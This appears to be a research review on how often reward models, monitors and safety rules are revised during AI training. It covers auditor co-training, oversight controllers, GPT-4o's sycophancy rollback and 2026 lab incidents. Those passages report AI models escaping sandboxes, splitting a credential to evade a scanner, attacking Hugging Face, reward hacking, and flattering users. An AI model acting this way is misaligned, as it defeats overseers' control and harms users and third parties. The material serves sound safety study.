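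Some evidence does favour the hypothesis. The reward model in *RLAnything* became worse at predicting outcomes when its own votes were given more weight, and the reward model that Baldo and colleagues retrained on labels from other models was soon exploited again. The judge trained just once on independent labels lasted through its run, while the prefix-value model that trained on them constantly, without balancing, did not. But these comparisons involve different models and tasks, and no study varied the label source and the update interval separately.

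The results more strongly support a narrower conclusion, that very frequent updates can be safe when an independent check supplies the labels and the reward model sees a reasonable balance of good and bad outputs on comparable problems. Cooper gets that balance from its pairs, the prefix-value model from its weights or its shifted boundary, and *RLAnything* partly from adjusting the difficulty of its tasks. Nobody has yet shown that a reward model can safely learn at every step from real people's judgements of tone or tact, where no program can supply the labels.

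Joint training can also lead a policy and its evaluator to converge on a new form of exploitation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey. Cooper is partly protected because its reference answers and checker never change. Dynalize has less protection because its policy and the model that applies the penalties are both Qwen models and may share blind spots. The same concern applies to an auditor trained alongside the model it inspects.

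*Calibrated Decision Rewards* includes a simple test of whether the judge stayed accurate during training. In every run, a checker compared each solution with the answer key and recorded a verdict, but the verdict counted towards the reward only in the run that trained on the answer key. In the other runs, the policy gained nothing by satisfying the checker, so if the judge had begun to accept wrong answers, the gap between its scores and the recorded verdicts would have widened.

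## A coding model and its auditor trained together

Developers can train a monitor by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each error it catches and a deduction for each false alarm. As the policy improves and makes fewer errors, checking brings the monitor less reward, so the training that makes errors rarer can also train the monitor to stop checking for them.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with two language models. The solver (the policy) writes code or declines to answer, and the auditor (its monitor) looks for bugs. Both learn in the fast loop, while a controller revises their rewards in the slow loop. The idea comes from the economics of crime, where an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of punishment. The models need not reason this way, because an "incentive" here is only a reward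 that makes some behaviour more likely after training.

### A balance that doesn't hold

In the simplest version, the solver gives a good answer with probability p, and the auditor checks it with probability q. A check always reveals whether the answer is good. The solver earns r_A unless a check finds a bad answer, in which case it earns a lower amount, r_M. A bad answer also earns the solver Ω, because ordinary training can favour making a plausible guess over admitting ignorance. The auditor earns r_catch for finding a bad answer, loses r_fp for checking a good one, and loses r_audit for every check.

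By giving a bad answer instead of a good one, the solver gains Ω but loses r_A − r_M with probability q. The advantage of good answers is therefore

solver's margin = q · (r_A − r_M) − Ω

For the auditor, the advantage of checking over doing nothing is

auditor's margin = (1 − p) · r_catch − p · r_fp − r_audit

Training makes good answers more common when the solver's margin is positive, and checks more common when the auditor's margin is positive. Both margins are zero at

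p = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

q = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side uses both of its options some of the time. With r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 1, Ω = 0.3 and r_A − r_M = 1, the solver gives good answers 40% of the time and the auditor checks 30% of all answers.

If the developer doubles the penalty gap, r_A − r_M, the audit rate halves to 15% and the share of good answers stays at 40%. Each check now deters the solver twice as much, so half as many checks deter it equally. To get more good answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising r_catch from 1 to 2 would raise the share to 60%.

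Political scientists and economists have long debated this result as the "paradox of penalties", and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim it as new. In laboratory experiments with people, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the formula predicts.

Unreliable checks make the results worse. If a check marks 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones as bad, an extended version of the formula gives 29% good answers and an audit rate of 43%.

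Training does not move the two models towards this equilibrium, however. Suppose good answers rise to 50%. The auditor now gets more reward by not checking, so it checks less. Once it checks fewer than 30% of answers, the solver gets more reward for bad answers than for good ones and gives more of them. When good answers fall below 40%, the auditor gets more reward by checking again, and the cycle repeats.

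If each side changes at a rate equal to its margin, the numbers above give

dp/dt = q − 0.3

dq/dt = 0.8 − 2p

Each side's rate of change depends only on the other side, so the trace of the coefficient matrix is zero. The linear pairs discussed earlier settled only when the trace was negative. Here p and q circle the equilibrium, and speeding up either side doesn't make them settle, because the trace stays at zero. If both sides update simultaneously in steps of 0.1, each circuit is about 56% wider than the last. If they take turns, the circles stop widening but don't move closer to the equilibrium.

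The outcome a developer wants most, good answers without any checks, isn't an equilibrium while Ω is above zero. Agarwal and colleagues argue that changing the rewards during training could still keep the models near that outcome, because the models adjust only gradually. Their paper doesn't prove that training with changing rewards converges.

### What happened on programming problems

Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model for programming. They trained on 3,609 problems, about nine-tenths of them from APPS, a public collection. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then saw the problem and the program, and either abstained or wrote a single test that a correct program should pass and this one should fail. The experiment used the problems' own tests as independent labels of whether each program was correct.

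Agarwal and colleagues gave every outcome a value:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1.0 |

The controller used these values to choose among eight sets of training rewards. The models trained on the chosen rewards rather than directly on the values. Some sets rewarded abstaining more, and others penalized missed bugs more. In each of 80 rounds, the solver trained for 75 updates with the auditor frozen, and then the auditor trained for 75 with the solver frozen. The controller measured the average value on held-out problems and chose the next set by Thompson sampling. This method adds random noise to each option's estimated value, with more noise for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest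 result.

Three other runs used the same total number of updates. One trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, another kept the default set from which the other seven sets were derived, and the third trained only the solver. Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination, and measured how often each solver produced one:

| Run | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
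| Start of the run with changing rewards | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 and 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

The run with changing rewards therefore ended with 52% fewer wrong programs than the best of the others.

Most of the improvement probably came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, 58% of its programs failed, which is not far below the rate at the start. But it had learned to abstain mostly on problems it would have failed. When it was forced to attempt the problems it would normally have abstained on, 86% of its programs failed. These figures imply that it abstained on about a third of the problems, which avoided about 29 wrong programs and lost about 5 correct ones for every 100 problems.

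A useless model can also have a low rate of wrong programs. A solver trained alone, with a small reward for abstaining, reduced its rate to 1.0% by abstaining 97.5% of the time.

The gain carried over only partly to 400 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The solver trained with changing rewards wrote wrong programs for 57% of them, compared with 84% for the one trained with 0 and 1. But it also solved fewer problems, and its average value was lower than the untrained model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver abstaining often on a harder set of problems. The value table probably contributed, because it makes a caught error worth five times as much as an abstention.

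#### The auditor that stopped auditing

In the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor was abstaining on 99.7% of programs by round 46, so nearly every wrong program went unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the problem their theory predicts, in which the solver improves until the auditor no longer gains enough by checking.

The default rewards make that explanation plausible. The auditor earned 1 for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm, lost 0.15 for a test that missed a bug, and earned 0.05 for abstaining on a correct program. Suppose its tests catch 30% of wrong programs and fail 20% of correct ones. When 60% of programs are wrong, on average a test earns 0.037 and abstaining earns 0.02. When only 40% are wrong, a test loses 0.042 and abstaining earns 0.03.

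However, about 60% of the programs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of that run, so the auditor still had many errors to find. The default rewards also deducted 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for abstaining on a wrong program. If 5% of the auditor's tests were invalid, this deduction alone would make abstaining the better choice even with 60% of programs wrong. Better fixed rewards might have kept the auditor active, as the rewards of 0 and 1 did without any deductions.

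It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The benefit may have come from switching itself, or from the average of the eight sets, some of which penalised the auditor for missing bugs. The comparison did not include a run that switched at random or a run with the averaged rewards, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

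### Forty revisions or 160

Agarwal and colleagues then varied how often the controller revised the rewards, while keeping the amount of training almost the same:

| Revisions | Updates per model between revisions | Total updates per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 6,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |
| 160 | 38 | 6,080 |

Of the runs with 40, 80 and 160 revisions, the one with 40 ended with the highest value on held-out problems. It also had the most correct programs and the fewest wrong ones. During training it stayed close to the run with 80 revisions, while the run with 160 stayed lower.

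Agarwal and colleagues suggest that 38 updates gave the models too little time to adapt to each set of rewards. The controller's measurements then partly reflected earlier sets, so it learned little about the current one. This fits the two-timescale theory described earlier.

The schedule also affected the controller's measurements and the length of the solver's turns. The controller discounted its old measurements by 10% at each revision, so it relied mostly on those from the last ten or so revisions. If the discount was the same in every run, ten revisions covered about 1,500 updates per model in the slowest schedule and 380 in the fastest. The solver and auditor took turns within each round, so the solver trained against a frozen auditor for 150 updates at a time in the slowest schedule and 38 in the fastest. The longer turns, rather than the less frequent reward changes, could have produced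 the better result.

Each schedule had only one seed. The test suggests that quadrupling the number of revisions didn't help in this system and may have hurt. It doesn't show that 150 updates is a good interval, because no run used a longer one, except those that never revised the rewards. It is also only indirect evidence about reward models. Each revision here switched to a ready-made set of rewards, whereas a new reward model needs human labels and testing.

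### A controller that tolerates late feedback

The controller in these experiments measured the results at the end of each round. In practice, the harm from an action may be discovered much later, and the delay equation given earlier shows that late corrections can destabilise a loop. However, Overman and Bayati (2026) proved in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that, for one kind of controller, a bounded delay adds only a temporary term to the average rate of harm.

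This controller operates on an agent in use and doesn't train it. At each step, a strong model proposes several actions, and weaker models, called overseers, score them. One of the actions is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of

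usefulness − λ · Δ

It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and adjusts the weight λ:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. Harm raises λ, which pushes the agent towards the default, and each harmless step lowers λ slightly.

If every loss becomes known within D steps, the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + [ (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + D + 1 ] / T

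where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_safe is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the default. Suppose the target is 5%, η is 0.1, λ₀ is 0 and λ_safe is 1. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 6.1% without delay and 11.1% with a delay of 50 steps. After 10,000 steps, the two bounds are 5.1% and 5.6%.

The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. But the default action must always be available and harmless, and the overseers must score every other action differently from it. The sets of possible situations and actions must be finite. Each loss must become known within D steps, and the controller must count it exactly once. Random errors in the measured losses average out over time, but a consistent bias may not.

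The guarantee doesn't prevent overshooting. In the example above, suppose every action the agent chooses is harmful until λ reaches 1. With a delay of 50 steps, the agent does harm 61 times in a row, and the late reports raise λ to about 5.8 after the harm has stopped. The agent then takes the default for about 1,000 steps, until λ falls below 1 and the harm starts again. The average rate of harm approaches 5%, but the agent keeps alternating between harmful actions and the default.

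In the delay equation, each overshoot is a new error that the next correction can make worse. In Overman and Bayati's system, an overshoot makes the agent too cautious, which doesn't count as a loss. Harm also stops once λ passes λ_safe, so after that only a limited number of late reports can push λ higher. With a reward model that can make answers either too long or too short, an overshoot in either direction is an error.

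Staying on the safe side makes the agent less useful. Overman and Bayati tested the controller with immediate feedback on 300 coding tasks, using an agent secretly instructed to insert a vulnerability in about half of them. With a 5% target, the share of accepted solutions containing the vulnerability was 5.0%, compared with 55% without oversight, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 29.0% to 14.3%. They add that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

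### Whether the monitor needs refreshing

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether old auditors still worked on newer solvers. They saved both models at eight points in the main run and measured the average value for each of the 64 solver-auditor pairs. On average across the solvers, the auditors stopped improving after round 22. The final solver scored 0.286 with the auditor from round 22 and 0.213 with the final auditor, a difference that could be due to chance.

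So an auditor that was 57 rounds old was still accurate. But the solver had trained against newer auditors during those rounds, so this test doesn't show whether the auditor would have stayed accurate if it had been frozen from round 22 and the solver had made more than 4,000 updates against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that a monitor used as a training penalty can lose accuracy as the policy adapts.

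In most direct comparisons, updated checkers do better than frozen ones. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy trained. Updating the two together reduced the verifier's errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks. *V₁* (2026) provides a cleaner test, because both versions of its model learned to verify solutions throughout the run. One version trained on solutions it had just written, and the other on solutions the starting model had written beforehand. The first version did better on every benchmark, which suggests that fresh examples matter in addition to continued training.

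Updating a verifier can also ruin it. *CoVerRL* (2026) had no answer key and used the policy's most common answer as the label. Without balanced training data, the verifier came to reject every solution, and accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to almost zero. Balancing the data prevented this, as it did for the prefix-value model described earlier. In a test on another model, a frozen verifier gave the policy almost no useful feedback.

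*ActProbe* (2026) automatically retrains a robot-failure detector from scratch at every policy update, using recent attempts and a fixed set of 200 attempts by the starting policy. The fixed set supplies examples of failure, which become rare in recent attempts as the robot improves. Each update also resets the alarm threshold to slightly above the 95th percentile for current successes. The simulator labels each attempt as a success or failure.

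In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the timing of the auditor's updates depend on its performance. They trained the auditor against a second model, the hacker, which earned reward for high reward-model scores and lost reward when the auditor flagged its answers. If the auditor learns too fast, the hacker gets no useful signal, and if the auditor learns too slowly, it misses new exploits. They therefore updated the auditor at fixed intervals at first, and later only when it had begun to accept too many of the hacker's recent answers. To prevent oscillation, they trained the hacker against a running average of the auditor, which trailed the latest version by about 200 updates.

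Beigi and colleagues then froze the auditor and trained a separate policy, reducing the reward for any answer the auditor found suspicious. On Llama-3.1-8B, 18.4% of the resulting programs cheated on their tests, compared with 56.9% under ordinary RLHF. The rate was 32.3% when they instead used the hacker's answers to retrain the reward model. They froze the auditor to keep the reward stable, and expected an ordinary policy to put less pressure on it than the hacker had. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the frozen auditor with one that kept learning.

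Wong and colleagues rebuilt a monitor between runs, training it on outputs from three earlier runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. They then repeated those runs and added seven with the training data in a different order. The monitor suppressed cheating in both groups, but its readings stayed steady only in the repeated runs. Outputs from earlier runs may therefore not fully replace outputs from the current one. The experiment used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and a loophole the researchers already knew about.

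These methods refresh the monitor at every update, on demand or between runs, but no comparison varied only the refresh interval. The best interval is so far unknown, even for code and mathematics, where a program can supply the labels. The evidence is even weaker for monitors that depend on human judgement.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger training run, in which the developers regularly audited a language-model agent's attempts at tasks. They used the findings to close loopholes in the tasks, while an automated grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. This is encouraging, but the figure includes only cheating that the checks detected, so it would also stay low if the checks had become less accurate.

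## GPT-4o in April 2025: a reward change that was rolled back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it praised users or agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), from 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May.

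OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday afternoon, before paying users did.

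### How flattery came to score well

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, among others.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users don't see the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, so this reward presumably came from a separate reward model trained on past ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

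An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while predicted user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The total reward depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Two teams might each propose a change that raises the weight from 10% to 20%. Training still favours the candid answer when either change is tested alone, but with both changes the weight is 30% and training favours flattery. The developer has introduced this fault by revising the reward. It is not staleness, degradation or target change, because neither signal has become less accurate and nobody's wishes have changed.

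OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, someone would have to repeat the training without the new reward and see whether the flattery disappeared.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattering users, so the developer rules were not at fault. But a rule affects the model only through the reward, and the new reward encouraged flattery.

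### Three good results and one bad impression

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that OpenAI tested several candidate versions this way. Users also returned to ChatGPT more often with the winning version, known inside the company as HH.

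Expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, were less happy, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. This account comes from some of the more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees interviewed by the New York Times, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

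Both versions may be true, since a discussion on Slack does not always become part of a formal review. Either way, OpenAI overruled the testers because their objection rested on impressions, while the evaluations and the user test looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. The offline evaluations didn't test for flattery, so the testers' impressions were the only check likely to catch it.

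### Why users' approval is a poor independent label

A thumbs-up from a person is not a fully independent label, because the policy can influence the person's opinion through the answer being rated. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Someone who hoped to open one might have given that answer a thumbs-up and discovered that the idea was bad only after losing money.

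Hired labellers can also be biased, like those who rewarded copied summaries in the GPT-2 experiments. But they usually have less at stake in a stranger's business plan, and a developer can instruct them, check their work and ask them to verify facts.

As with the copied summaries, collecting more ratings or retraining more often does not remove a bias that most raters share. Users also adapt to an assistant over time, so their later ratings partly reflect its earlier answers.

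OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when bad advice has visible consequences. However, a model can also influence long-term satisfaction, and someone who comes to depend on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for months.

Ratings are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could send answers rated thumbs-down to independent labellers instead of rewarding the policy for avoiding complaints. This would still miss most flattery, because few people complain about being flattered.

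### Too quick, or quick enough?

HH replaced GG, a version OpenAI had released about four weeks earlier, in late March. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. He asked colleagues to look into it. After HH failed, he wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, so GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI had therefore released another revision before it understood the effects of the previous one.

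In that sense the slow loop was too quick, but waiting would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to measure sycophancy. A longer A/B test based on approval might well have chosen HH again. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Delaying the launch until such a test was ready would probably have helped more than a fixed, longer interval between updates.

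The quick reversal limited people's exposure to HH. OpenAI introduced a new system prompt about three days after the first users got the update, and completed the rollback within about five. If HH had stayed in use until the next major update, at the usual pace of one every ten weeks, it could have lasted until July. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few more weeks would have greatly increased exposure.

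The speed of the rollback depended on how obvious the fault was. Users posted examples of absurd praise almost immediately, whereas GG's milder flattery had not caused a similar outcry in a month.

The rollback also restored GG, the version that Altman had just described as sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe harmful conversations continuing through the spring and summer, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalised and three died. These cases show why removing the most obvious version of a fault may not be enough, though they don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

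Withdrawing GPT-4o became harder as people grew attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, about six months after the first attempt, whereas replacing HH had taken a day.

Being able to roll back a change therefore justifies quick revisions only if the developer has an earlier version known to be free of the fault, can notice the fault soon, and can act before users depend on the new behaviour.

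### When the change is an instruction

In July 2025 xAI had a much shorter failure with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added old instructions to those Grok received. These included instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot that afternoon, 16 hours after the update went live.

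A written instruction takes effect in the next reply, without any training. A bad instruction is therefore dangerous immediately, but it is also easier to diagnose. xAI tested the bot with different instructions and identified three lines that it believed caused the problem. To test a reward change this way, OpenAI would have to train a new model for each combination of rewards.

Deleting an instruction removes its direct effect, but deleting a reward doesn't change a policy already trained on it, so the developer has to restore an earlier policy or train a new one. Restoring an earlier policy can be quick, as OpenAI showed, but it discards any other improvements from the update. A deleted instruction can also return if it remains elsewhere in the software, as xAI's old lines did.

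OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's outputs less than further training does. Developers can therefore use them to contain a problem quickly while they look for its cause in training.

### Whether OpenAI's new checks held

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
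- It would add sycophancy tests and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest progress is on sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

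If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, those figures could overstate the improvement. Outside research reduces this concern. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports two such findings, citing the Wall Street Journal. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

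OpenAI also became quicker to publish its tests of smaller updates. It changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, more than three weeks later. In August 2026, it released an update to GPT-5.6 together with safety evaluations, which included its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

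It is harder to tell whether testers' objections now carry more weight. The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The checks could still miss side effects of rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed the rise but was not alarmed, and it connected the habit to the Nerdy personality only after the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

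OpenAI then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its data contained many examples of the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit.

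Hands-on testing worked in this case. An instruction was a reasonable response to a harmless habit, but a harmful one could spread the same way. Once a policy's outputs enter the training data for its successor, removing the reward that produced them no longer undoes the change.

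## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: revising monitors and rules after incidents

AI companies seldom publish the dates when they change their monitors and rules, so outsiders can rarely tell how slowly those changes happen. After a series of security incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published many of these dates. Outsiders can now work out how long each company took to notice a problem, change its safeguards and resume training, though almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves.

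### OpenAI: from nine days to 15 minutes

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them.

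OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable alone. The company withdrew the model and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It tested the monitor by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved, then restored limited access. Access returned "several weeks" before OpenAI's post of 20 July, but the post doesn't give the withdrawal date, so the length of this revision is unknown.

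From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. *Research acceleration* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company shut down the service that runs containers (isolated software environments) for training that same day. OpenAI later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

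| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July: attack on Hugging Face begins | 20 July: OpenAI traces it to its agents | 9 days |
| 20 July: attack traced | 18 August: OpenAI announces a training pause and wider monitoring | 29 days |
| 20 July: attack traced | 28 August: largest training run restarts | 39 days |
| 28 August: largest run restarts | 20 September: a research model reaches the internet | 23 days |
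| 20 September: wider pause begins | 1 October: training resumes | 11 days |
| 1 October: training resumes | 23 October: OpenAI announces this | 22 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The pause had apparently ended by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives that run's restart date and adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

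The September pause was shorter, but it also stopped OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and that they found unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed.

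Detection became much faster between the two incidents. The September model got out through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

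The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what the agents had done. The September figure is better evidence, because nobody knew about that fault in advance. But both figures describe behaviour that the monitor caught. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

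Much of the improvement may have come from monitoring more activity. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its models and frontier training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The attack began in an evaluation. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented it. If that's right, the company already had adequate safeguards and needed to apply them to evaluations too.

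### Anthropic: three days in training, three months in evaluations

Anthropic's delays varied even more. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was reward hacking (earning reward without doing the assigned task). The model wrote notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer and added disclaimer after disclaimer to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior began, and changed the tasks that had taught the behavior. The feedback delay was therefore only a few days.

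Anthropic took far longer to notice what its models did in evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator mistakenly left internet access open. The earliest happened in April, according to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and found and reported the incidents within a week. Casar's office argues in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

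Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By 31 August, 32 days after the disclosure, it had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from an evaluation before they run, and had asked outside evaluators to monitor their tests continuously.

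A gap in coverage can last even longer if nothing visibly goes wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but they didn't run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026. Weekly improvements to the classifiers in that period would not have affected those conversations.

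### How often the written rules change

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least five numbered versions in between (5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6), or about one new version every two months. It published its main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and first fully replaced them 16 months later, in April 2025.

Anthropic's rules have changed at a similar pace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable, dates from September 2023, according to Anthropic's transparency pages. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, making two major revisions in 29 months, or about one every 14 or 15 months.

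By this rough count, a company releases about seven versions of a model under one version of its rules. The count somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many numbered models are small improvements and companies also edit or add to their rules between major versions. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The strict requirements of July and August also took effect before any rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress.

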